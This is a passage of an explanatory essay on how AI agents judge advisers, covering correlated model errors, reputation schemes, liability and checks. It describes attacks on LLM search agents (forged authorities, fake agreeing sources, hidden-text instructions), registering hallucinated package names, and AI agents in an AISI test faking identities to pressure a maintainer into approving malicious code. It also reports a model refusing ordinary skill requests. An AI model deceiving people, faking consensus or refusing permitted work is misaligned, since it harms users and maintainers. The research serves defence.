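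Looking at advisers in pairs can hide the risk that they all fail together. Suppose three advisers are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, just as independent advisers would be. All three could still be wrong together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. That was only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

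Choosing a second adviser from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their separate error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

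Suppose two advisers each recommend 20% of bad products. If they were independent, they would both recommend 4% of bad products. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family, which would raise that share to 9.8%. Their figure for pairs from different families, 0.26, would raise it to 8.2%. If each adviser recommended only 10% of bad products, the share would be 4.2% even at the higher correlation.

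Measurements across 15 open-weight models fit this pattern. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With a different method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, mixing families raised the rate slightly.

A poll can do worse than its best member. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Kohli's panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one set of sentences and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. An agent often doesn't know which adviser is best, so a vote may still protect it from picking a poor one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models made independent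 errors, the best panel would consist of the most accurate ones. A weaker but different model can be worth including when errors are correlated.

An agent can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. The check can't expose a consistent mistake, or a paid adviser that always prefers the same product.

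Nearly all of this evidence is about advisers' competence. Their interests may be less correlated than their errors, because companies earn money from different products, so checking one model's advice against a rival's may still reveal a commercial bias.

### When one author writes all the sources

Advisers that search the web also depend on the pages they find, and one person can write several of those pages. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test of how often such pages lead an agent to recommend what their author wants. The test has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements to take for type 2 diabetes. Each of 13 models answered every question once with ordinary search results and six times with manipulated ones, for a total of 308 cases per model.

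The researchers used five kinds of manipulation, one of them in two versions. False pages replaced the top result or the top three results in a list of ten.

| Manipulated evidence | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in a page, written as an instruction | 0.3% |
| Hidden text in a page, written as evidence | 2.4% |
| A search summary making a claim that the page doesn't contain | 1.2% |
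| One source with forged authority, such as a fake journal | 14.2% |
| Three sources of different types that agree without citing one another | 24.8% |
| A forged authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% with GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. With ordinary search results, no model recommended the attacker's product in any of the 572 cases. The models largely ignored hidden instructions but were much more likely to accept false evidence from sources that seemed authoritative or agreed with one another. In the last row of the table, the review and the forum post openly depend on the forged authority, so like Goldman's followers they should add little, but the combination still worked best on average.

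Chen and colleagues then varied the number of false sources, using only Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating a single source or changing where the false results appeared in the list made almost no difference. Each false page replaced an honest one, which could explain part of the increase, but repeated copies also replaced honest pages and had no such effect. Gemini 3 Flash apparently discounted obvious copies but treated sources that looked different as independent.

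Telling the agent to look for agreement helped only partly. The researchers gave three models a defensive prompt that told them, among other things, to require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6%, and MiniMax-M2.7's fell from 17.4% to 6.1%. But an attacker can satisfy that requirement by writing three pages. Against the chain of citations, Gemini 3 Flash did no better with the prompt (68.2%) than without it (65.9%).

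Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the false results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini searched less and seems to have relied more on its existing knowledge. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the false pages and judged the answers, but its results barely changed when Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a sample of the pages. Claude Opus 4.7 also agreed with every judgment it rechecked. The test assumes that the attacker has already got the pages into the search results, so the rates don't show how often such attacks succeed on the open web.

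Repetition can sway a model when it seems to come from different people. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) added a sentence of general praise, with no new facts, to some reviews of the product that a model had ranked last. The more reviews they changed, the higher two models ranked the product. Their remedy extracts claims about specific features, discards general praise and merges claims that mean the same thing, so that fifty reviewers who praise the battery count once. This limits the effect of repetition, but it doesn't check whether the battery is good, and it discards the extra weight that fifty honest reviewers deserve.

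AI agents can invent supporters too. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents in a July 2026 test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) created fake online identities to press a software project's maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI published a further analysis of the incident in October.

### Agreement about what to install

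In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a skill, an installable package that gives an agent a new ability. A bad recommendation here becomes a command that installs the attacker's package. The models were given ten high-stakes tasks for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, along with either ordinary search results or three false sources that agreed on an invented skill.

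| Search results | Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rejected OpenClaw or its skills as an option | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ordinary | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False consensus | Recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

These two models were the most resistant of the 13 in the main test. GPT-5.4-mini may have failed here because relying on existing knowledge helps little when the skill is new. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every invented skill, but it did not help find a real one on these tasks.

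The researchers repeated the attack on two other collections of skills. In 18 cases across all three collections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the invented skills, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no false rejections in three ordinary cases from one of the other collections or in eight involving other developer tools, so its refusals may have been specific to OpenClaw. The refusals also depended on what was at stake. When the researchers changed four tasks so that the skill only read data, for example summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of them.

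These samples are too small to show how common either mistake is. They do show that a model can have a low rate of accepting false advice because it rejects nearly all advice, and that a model that resists a false consensus about familiar products may accept one about unfamiliar software.

### Advisers with opposed interests

An agent may learn more from two advisers who want different things than from two who seem neutral. In 2001, the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the cheap-talk model to a listener who consults two well-informed, biased experts in turn. In their model, consulting both always helps if the experts want to push the decision in opposite directions, but is never better than consulting one if they want to push it the same way.

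In the earlier server example, an adviser with an incentive to get the agent to rent too large a server has no reason to correct another with the same incentive, but an adviser with an incentive to recommend a smaller server does. Even then, a single round of advice doesn't reveal everything, but Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate with a chance to rebut can.

Opposed interests also help in the simpler model with bought advisers. Suppose two advisers both say "buy", and each has a 30% chance of having been bought. As before, a bought adviser always says what its sponsor wants.

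| Who may have bought the advisers | Likelihood ratio when both say "buy" | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The same seller, both or neither | 2.6 | 73% |
| The seller, each separately | 4.5 | 82% |
| The seller for one, a rival for the other | 9.5 | 90% |
| Nobody | 20 | 95% |

As with a single adviser, a "buy" recommendation keeps its full weight if only a rival might have paid off the adviser. If the two advisers disagree, each giving the advice its possible sponsor would want, the agent learns almost nothing and its belief stays near 50%.

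In 2002, Marco Battaglini showed that two biased advisers can reveal everything they know, however strong their biases, if the decision has more than one dimension and the biases point in different directions. Suppose an agent has to choose the size of a server and the length of the contract. One adviser wants too large a server but has no stake in the contract's length, while the other wants too long a contract but has no stake in the server's size. The agent can ask the first about the length and the second about the size, and each has a reason to answer truthfully. If the biases are more complicated, the agent has to find a combination of the two choices for each adviser on which that adviser and the agent want the same thing.

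Both results require the agent to know which way each adviser is biased, and it can't know this when their interests are hidden. If the agent believes that a seller may have bought one adviser and a rival the other, it will be 90% confident when both say "buy". If the same seller may in fact have bought both, it should be only 73% confident. In the server example, an agent that doesn't know the biases might ask each adviser about the choice on which that adviser wants to mislead it. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should believe when they can't tell which experts are biased, and suggests that they often can't tell.

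The economists also assume that the experts know the truth, so the experts disagree only because they want different things. But two tools with opposed incentives that read the same outdated security notice would both be wrong, and neither could correct the other.

Advisers whose interests differ in one respect may share an interest in another. Two rival laptop sellers each gain by pointing out the other's faults, but neither gains by saying that the principal's old laptop is good enough. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded research on more promising drugs, which would explain some of the difference. But competing companies all want their own drugs to look good, so the studies they fund may agree partly because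 of this shared interest, even without coordination.

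## Track records, reputation and liability

An agent that uses the same adviser many times can check how the adviser's past recommendations turned out. It can also draw on other agents' experience, which helps when it has never used an adviser before. A reputation is a summary of an adviser's past conduct that others use to predict its next advice. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe the usual arrangement, in which parties rate each other after a transaction and the combined ratings produce a score. As a side effect, the score gives the parties a reason to behave well.

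A reputation must be attached to an identity that stays the same from one contact to the next, such as a name or a cryptographic key. Certification is a third party's statement about an adviser, for example that a registered company runs it. A new tool can have a certified identity but no reputation, and a tool with thousands of good ratings may have an operator nobody can trace.

The operator of a model-driven adviser can also replace the model, rewrite the system prompt or sign a new sponsor overnight without changing the adviser's name. The adviser's earlier track record then applies to a service that no longer exists.

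### Turning ratings into a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a simple formula for an adviser with r good outcomes and s bad ones:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The score is the probability that the next outcome will be good, if the agent began by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An adviser with 18 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 19/22, or 0.86, compared with a raw success rate of 0.90. An adviser with no record scores 0.5, and one good outcome raises that only to 0.67.

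Because advisers change, Jøsang and Ismail give old ratings less weight. Each time a new rating arrives, they multiply the weight of all earlier ones by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the adviser with 18 good outcomes and two bad ones scores 0.73 if the bad ones came last and 0.88 if they came first. This discounting also limits how much evidence the agent can accumulate, so at 0.9 even an endless run of good outcomes can't raise the score above 0.92.

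The system can also give more weight to ratings from reputable raters and to ratings of expensive transactions. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales.

### Deciding whose ratings count

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduces a way to weight ratings by the rater's own reputation. The method was designed for file-sharing networks, where some participants supply fake files.

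Each participant counts its good downloads from every other participant and subtracts the bad ones. It replaces negative totals with zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1, which prevents anyone from gaining influence by handing out enormous scores. The overall trust in participant k is then:

t(k) = (1 − a) × Σ c(j, k) × t(j) + a × p(k)

c(j, k) is the share of participant j's trust that goes to k, and the sum is over all participants. The last term gives some trust in advance to a few participants known to be reliable, such as the network's designers. p(k) is k's share of that advance trust, and a is the weight given to it. Since each participant's trust depends on everyone else's, the computer repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

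Suppose a network has a pre-trusted participant, an honest one and two colluders who give all their trust to each other. If neither of the other participants trusts the colluders, the colluders' trust falls to zero. Now suppose the honest participant gives one colluder a tenth of its trust after a good download and gives the rest to the pre-trusted participant. The pre-trusted participant gives all its trust to the honest one. With a at 0.1, the colluders end up with 30% of all trust. Without the advance trust, they would end up with all of it, because trust would flow into the pair and never out.

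In simulations where 40% of participants colluded to supply fakes, the method cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest participants' mistakes. When the colluders supplied genuine files in half of their uploads, the share of fake downloads rose to 28%.

Colluders could also divide the work, with some supplying only genuine files and using the trust they earned to vouch for others who supplied fakes. The group then had to upload about 400 genuine files to spread 5,000 fakes, compared with more than 1,000 when every colluder supplied both. The reputation method assumes that participants who supply honest files also give honest ratings. An operator could exploit the same assumption by running an excellent free weather tool that vouches for its biased shopping tool.

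Always choosing the participant with the highest score can also concentrate the work on one participant. When Kamvar and colleagues tried this with 20 honest participants, one came to handle most of the downloads, and it was a different one in each run. They therefore chose at random, with better odds for trusted participants and a 10% chance of choosing one with no trust.

### Fake names and new names

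One operator can pose as many raters or advisers. Douceur (2002) proves in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a dishonest participant can always present several identities, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

One possible defence is to make every identity solve a computing puzzle at the same time. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 100 participants. If the puzzles come at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computers to create any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If a new identity needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker that controls five identities can admit as many more as it likes.

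A central authority can solve the problem only if it gives each entity a single identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no way to ensure this. Domain names, for instance, come from a central system, but one operator can buy hundreds of them.

An adviser can also escape a bad record by changing its name. A tool with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 0.25 under the beta formula, but would score 0.5 as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study a convention that removes this advantage by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment until they have built a reputation. This also penalises honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people meet at random, can change names and occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces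 much more cooperation. They also describe pseudonyms that are free but can't be replaced, which would let an honest newcomer show that it hasn't abandoned an earlier name.

The disadvantage of starting under a new name can be fairly small in practice. In 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues reported an experiment in which an established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name. In a smaller comparison among new names, one or two negative ratings had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay.

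Ratings may also be too generous. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites a finding by Resnick and colleagues that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated. This suggests that people returned good ratings and retaliated against bad ones. An agent may face similar pressure if a tool can rate it back or refuse it service.

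### Earning trust in order to spend it

An adviser can build a good record honestly and then exploit it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. That person benefits from becoming credible by giving accurate and valuable information, but in some situations then benefits from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) apply such ideas to secret intelligence sources and note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

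Suppose a shopping tool earns $2 per purchase and expects 30 more purchases from agents that trust it. Its reputation with them is then worth $60. If one bad recommendation would end all that business, the tool has a financial reason to refuse a seller who offers $50 for a bad recommendation, but not one who offers $100. A long record of good outcomes on small purchases is therefore weak evidence about how the tool will behave on a large one, where a seller may offer more.

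Agents can limit the risk by starting with small purchases and giving more weight to ratings of expensive ones. This works less well against an operator that serves many agents at once, because the operator can change its system prompt and influence thousands of purchases before the first bad laptop arrives.

### Identity and reputation schemes for agents

Some recent schemes try to give agents lasting identities. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents find and message one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, provider, skills and address. The provider can sign the card cryptographically so others can detect forgeries. A valid signature doesn't reveal who pays for the agent's advice, and the protocol doesn't include a reputation score.

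ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registries that could be another source of reputation. They record agents' identities, clients' feedback and the results of independent checks on agents' work. ERC-8004 acknowledges that fake accounts can inflate ratings. It leaves anyone using the ratings to choose which raters to count, a problem that EigenTrust handles by trusting a few participants in advance.

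The number of agents in such a registry would be poor evidence that people use it, because one operator can register many agents. Ratings tied to real payments between unrelated parties would be better evidence, though they would still reflect only what clients noticed.

### Why a good record can hide an interest

In the earlier example with a bought adviser, the agent gives a 30% chance that the seller has bought it. A bought adviser recommends every product, while an honest one recommends 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones. If the adviser recommends a product that proves bad, the chance that it has been bought becomes:

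0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68

The table compares this probability with the beta score, assuming the agent has logged every product it asked about and eventually learned whether each was good. The score counts a correct warning as a good outcome.

| The adviser's record | Beta score | Chance that the seller has bought it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended one product, which was good | 0.67 | 32% |
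| Recommended one product, which was bad | 0.33 | 68% |
| Recommended ten products, all good | 0.92 | 55% |
| Recommended twenty products, 18 good and 2 bad | 0.86 | 99% |
| Recommended ten good products and warned against a bad one | 0.92 | 0% |

Ten successful recommendations make the agent more suspicious, as ten unanimous advisers did earlier, because an honest adviser would recommend all ten good products only 35% of the time. A single warning shows that the adviser is honest, because in this simple example a bought adviser never gives one.

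Public ratings rarely include such warnings, because people don't rate laptops they decided not to buy. If the log contains only recommended products, what it shows about the adviser depends on the share of products in the market that are good. Suppose it again shows 18 good outcomes and 2 bad ones. If half of all products are good, a bought adviser would have recommended about ten bad ones, so the chance that the seller has bought this adviser falls below 0.1%. If 90% are good, recommending everything would produce this record on average, and the chance rises to 63%. An agent therefore needs to compare an adviser's record with the results of choosing products at random.

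An adviser may also be biased about only one kind of product. Suppose a shopping tool has given 95 good recommendations for books and cables. A laptop maker pays the tool, and only one of the tool's five laptop recommendations was good. Its overall score is 0.95, but its score for laptops alone is 0.29. Separate scores for each kind of product would expose the problem, but each would rest on fewer outcomes, and an agent buying its first laptop would have no record to use.

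Even separate scores can miss a bias that leaves customers satisfied. If a sponsored laptop works well but costs $80 more than an equally good one, the buyer will probably still rate it highly. In the e-book experiment described earlier, persuasive chatbots greatly increased the share of readers who chose sponsored books, but readers were about as willing to keep their choices. Satisfaction ratings would probably not have revealed the sponsorship.

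### Honest advisers that want to look unbiased

Concern for reputation can also distort honest advice. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants. The listener suspects that the adviser is biased towards one decision. Recommending that decision would strengthen the suspicion, so the adviser has a reason to recommend the other one even when it is worse. If the adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information.

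In the repeated version of Morris's model, the adviser cares about its reputation only because it wants its good advice to influence later decisions. An honest adviser has the same motive in the bought-adviser example. A recommendation raises the agent's belief that a product is good from 50% to 68% before the agent has cleared the adviser, and from 50% to 82% afterwards. An honest adviser could therefore gain influence by warning against a good product early on. The agent would then skip the product and might never learn that the warning was wrong.

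Reputation doesn't always push advice in this direction. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, identify circumstances in which unbiased experts take the suspect position to protect their reputations. So an agent that knows an adviser cares about its reputation can't correct for that in a fixed direction.

### Whether models use an adviser's history

A track record is useful only if the agent uses it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this by giving them a question, several peers' answers to it, and the same peers' answers to five earlier questions. The history did not mark which answers were right, so the models had to judge that themselves.

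In the first tests, one of two peers had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by rewarding correct final answers. They then made the reliable peer wrong and the unreliable one right on the final question. A model that relied on the peers' track records should have done much worse. In another version, both peers were wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers when the models could read the peers' reasoning on the final question.

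| Model and task | Peers behave as before | Peers swap | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, programming | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, programming | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Swapping the peers made little difference, so the models had mostly ignored the history. They relied heavily on the peers' current answers and reasoning (last column).

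Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first read only the history and summarized how reliable each peer was. It then received that summary with the new question and the peers' answers, so the summary could not be influenced by how convincing those answers sounded. When the peers gave only their final answers, this raised Qwen's success rate in programming from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%, even without training. When Qwen could read the peers' reasoning and was trained with an added reward for naming the reliable peer, it reached 100% on both tasks.

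The researchers also tested larger models with four peers, three of which argued for wrong answers. On 90 general-knowledge questions where peers gave only their answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% without any history and 96.7% with the two-step method. GPT-5-mini improved only from 84.4% to 85.6%. These comparisons show that a summary of the history can help large models. They don't show that the models would have ignored the history without a summary, because the baseline had no history.

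The improvement made Gemini 3 Flash vulnerable to a peer that had earned its trust. When the reliable peer turned wrong and a previously unreliable one turned right, its score fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini's fell only to 81.1%, apparently because it relied more on its own judgment. On 40 difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 35% when all four peers were wrong, and 55% when it also received an answer it had worked out independently. (This test used the version of the method that asks the model to name the most reliable peer.)

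Models also had trouble judging a peer's history when the questions in it were too hard for them. On the science questions, two small models picked out the reliable peer 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, while the larger models tested did so at least 85% of the time. Advice on purchases may be harder still to judge, because past recommendations alone don't show an agent whether the laptops lasted. The peers' records were also much clearer than most advisers' would be, since in the deceptive tests one peer was always right and the others were always wrong.

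### Reputation and liability in a simulated market

Erlei and Meub used their GPT-5.1 market to compare reputation with two other ways to restrain expert advisers. Verifiability required experts to charge for the treatment they actually provided, and liability required them to solve the customer's problem.

Each market had four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, gained 10 if an expert solved it, and paid the expert either way. A customer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. The experts knew which problem each customer had. As before, the cheap treatment cost them 2 and solved only small problems, and the expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds.

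Under verifiability, prices of 3 and 7 give an expert no motive to mislead, but other prices can. The table adds what each offer is worth to the customer:

| Prices | Expert's profit, cheap and expensive | Treatment that pays best | Customer's average gain if the expert chooses by profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Neither | 5, if the expert is honest |
| 3 and 9 | 1 and 3 | Expensive | 1 |
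| 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | Cheap | 1 |

Customers should therefore accept the first offer and refuse the other two. GPT-5.1's choices did not follow this reasoning. In one-round markets, experts with no instructions about their goals set average prices of 4 and 7, and every customer bought from them. Experts told to maximise their own payoff set average prices of 5 and 9, which would have given them a profit of 3 from either treatment, but no customer bought.

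Another reason the customers may have been right to refuse is that equal markups don't guarantee honest treatment. Experts told to maximise their own payoff still intended to cheat widely, even though equal profits gave them nothing to gain from it.

A shopping tool could apply the same idea by earning a fixed fee on every laptop it sells. A 10% commission pays $50 on a $500 laptop and $150 on a $1,500 one, which gives the tool an incentive to recommend the more expensive laptop. A fixed $50 fee removes that incentive, though the tool still earns nothing if it advises the customer to keep an old laptop.

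Liability worked much better than verifiability in the one-round markets. Without either rule, customers almost always stayed out, unless the experts had instructions to maximise the combined payoff of both sides. With liability, all customers took part whatever instructions the experts had. Even at a price of 8, a customer was sure to gain 2, which is more than the 1.6 from staying out. The experts still overcharged when they could, but this only moved money from customers to experts, and every problem was still solved.

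Erlei and Meub tested reputation in markets that lasted 16 rounds. In some markets, the experts kept the same labels, so each customer could remember how an expert had treated it, but not how that expert had treated others. In the rest, the labels changed every round. The table gives the four customers' combined earnings when experts could freely choose both the treatment and the price.

| Experts' instructions | Recognisable experts | Unrecognisable experts |
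|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | $184 | $103 |
| Maximise own payoff | $55 | $160 |

Customers who stayed out for all 16 rounds would together have earned $102. Reputation therefore helped when the experts had no stated goal, but when experts pursued their own payoff, customers who could recognise them earned less than they would have by staying out. These customers kept returning to experts who had cheated them, apparently because the prices were low.

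Reputation had only a small effect on cheating itself. Experts with no stated goal gave the cheap treatment for 99.8% of big problems when customers couldn't recognise the expert and for 86.7% when they could. In a 2011 experiment with people, under nearly the same rules, the figures were 73% and 64%. Once experts also had to charge for the treatment they provided, reputation lowered the human figure from 53% to 36%, but the GPT-5.1 experts cheated in over 99% of cases with or without it. Telling the experts to care about fairness or the combined payoff nearly eliminated this kind of cheating, but a customer can't choose the expert's instructions.

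Reputation may have a larger effect in real markets than in these 16-round ones. Standard theory predicts no effect here, because an expert has no reason to protect its reputation in the last round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Real advisers seldom know when their last customer will arrive, and public ratings would let customers learn from one another. The results also come from a single model playing both experts and customers, and Erlei and Meub tested liability only in one-round markets.

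### What liability would require

The simulation's software enforced liability automatically by not letting an expert leave a problem unsolved. Outside it, a wronged principal would have to find out who runs the adviser, show what it recommended, prove that the advice fell below some standard and caused a loss, and collect the money. Erlei and Meub note that fraud and negligence by experts are often impossible to prove. Jøsang and Ismail write that in online trade it is often unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction, and a case can cost more than the transaction was worth.

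Liability deters a profit-seeking adviser only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from bad advice. Suppose a tool earns an extra $40 by recommending a bad laptop, and one buyer in ten can prove it. The penalty must then be more than $400. Refunding a $600 laptop would be enough, because refunds would cost the tool an average of $60 per bad recommendation. If only one buyer in twenty could prove it, the average cost would fall to $30, and bad advice would be profitable again.

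Honest advisers would also pay for their mistakes. If half of all laptops are bad and an honest tool recommends 20% of the bad ones, it makes ten bad recommendations for every 100 laptops it assesses. If one of those ten leads to a successful claim, the tool pays one $600 refund, or $6 per laptop assessed. A small tool that earns less than $6 per laptop assessed would have to close or recommend fewer laptops.

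A narrower rule could penalise only undisclosed payments. Honest mistakes would then go unpunished, and a payment may leave bank records that are easier to interpret than a disputed recommendation. But the principal would need access to those records, and the rule wouldn't cover a preference that came from training.

An operator could also deposit money with a third party before giving advice, so that a principal with a valid claim could be paid without suing. The third party would need a test it could apply without relying on the operator. It could check whether a software package had a publicly known vulnerability when it was recommended, but deciding whether a laptop was the best choice for a particular person would be much harder.

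## When to check advice, and when to do without it

Refunds and penalties take effect only after bad advice has done harm. An agent can often avoid the harm by first verifying the recommended option in a way that doesn't depend on the adviser, such as testing code or looking up a laptop's price at another shop.

### What a check is worth

Every check takes time, money or computing, so it is worth doing only if the result could change what the agent does. An agent that will buy the same laptop whatever a price comparison shows gains nothing from the comparison. Decision theorists call the benefit of a check the value of information. It is how much better the agent does on average when it can act on the result than when it has to decide without it.

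Suppose that following a bad recommendation costs $100, and that a check costs $3 and catches 90% of bad recommendations. If the agent would otherwise follow the advice, and p is the chance that the advice is bad, the check prevents an average loss of 0.9 × $100 × p. This is more than the $3 cost of the check when p is above 3/90, or about 3.3%.

There is also an upper limit. Suppose following a good recommendation gains 20 and ignoring the adviser gains nothing. The table shows the average result of each policy.

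| Chance that the advice is bad | Follow without checking | Check first | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.8 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| 30% | −16 | 8 | 0 |
| 70% | −64 | −4 | 0 |

Without a check, the agent should ignore the adviser once the chance of bad advice passes 17%. Above that point, the check lets the agent accept good advice it would otherwise refuse. The check stops being worthwhile at about 57%, where the gains from good advice no longer outweigh the effort of checking and the harm from bad advice that the check misses. False alarms narrow the range at both ends. If the check also rejects 10% of good recommendations, it is worthwhile only when the chance of bad advice is between about 5% and 54%.

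### Advisers that adapt to the checks

These thresholds treat the chance of bad advice as fixed, but an adviser with something to gain can adapt to the checks. If an agent checks only laptops that cost more than $1,000, a dishonest operator can limit its bad recommendations to cheaper laptops. Similarly, if an agent checks only when it expects at least 3.3% of the advice to be bad, an adviser can stay just under that rate, and the agent can lose up to 3.3 per recommendation on average.

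Random checks are harder to avoid. Suppose the operator gains 10 from each bad recommendation that the agent follows, but loses 40 in future business when a check exposes one. If the agent checks a random share q of recommendations and catches 90% of the bad ones it checks, a bad recommendation earns the operator on average:

(1 − 0.9q) × 10 − 0.9q × 40 = 10 − 45q

This falls below zero when q is above 22%. By checking 23% of recommendations, the agent loses about 0.7 per recommendation, much less than the 3.3 it could lose otherwise. Almost every check will then find nothing wrong, so each one looks like a waste by the earlier rule. But the checks are useful because they deter the operator from making bad recommendations.

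The agent needs fewer checks when the operator loses more from being caught. If the operator lost 190, for example because agents shared their findings, checking 6% of recommendations would be enough. The agent needs to check more often when the operator gains more from a bad recommendation. If the operator gained 100 from one and still lost 40 when caught, the agent would have to check 79% of recommendations.

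Checks can't deter an operator that loses nothing by being exposed. Even if the agent checked everything, it would still miss 10% of the bad advice. Such operators are a realistic worry in marketplaces where new names are easy to get. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious packages for agents on one marketplace and found that attackers often republish the same package under a new name or author. Random checks also don't deter honest mistakes or preferences that came from training, because neither involves weighing the risk of exposure.

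### What an agent can check in the three cases

The three cases from the beginning differ in what a check can reveal and when.

| Advice about | What the agent can check first | Typical cost | What may appear only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The code itself, its behaviour in tests, its publisher's history | Seconds for a lookup, weeks for a proof | Behaviour that the tests didn't trigger |
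| A laptop | Price, specifications, return terms | A few searches | Battery wear, faults, poor durability |
| Security guidance | Whether the source is official, what the change would do | A few lookups or a question to the person responsible | Whether it prevented a break-in, which may never become clear |

Economists similarly distinguish between qualities buyers can inspect before a purchase, qualities they discover through use, and qualities they may be unable to judge even afterwards.

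### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes tell users to install packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examines 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The models produced 205,474 different invented names.

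An attacker can ask a model for code many times, collect the names of nonexistent packages it recommends, and upload malicious packages under those names. If a developer or agent later asks a similar question, the model may suggest one of those names, and the installation command then fetches the attacker's package. The attacker benefits from the model's mistake even though the model has no hidden interest in making it.

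Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it named. All five had 104 invented names in common, so asking a second model won't always expose the error. The models answered without tools, and Churilov notes that an agent that can look things up might not invent names at all.

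Looking the name up in the public registry takes almost no effort, but it gives little protection against this attack. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and does no harm. If an attacker has registered it, the lookup finds a package, just as it would for a genuine name. The lookup can still stop an agent from leaving an unregistered name in a project's installation files, where it would become dangerous if an attacker registered it later.

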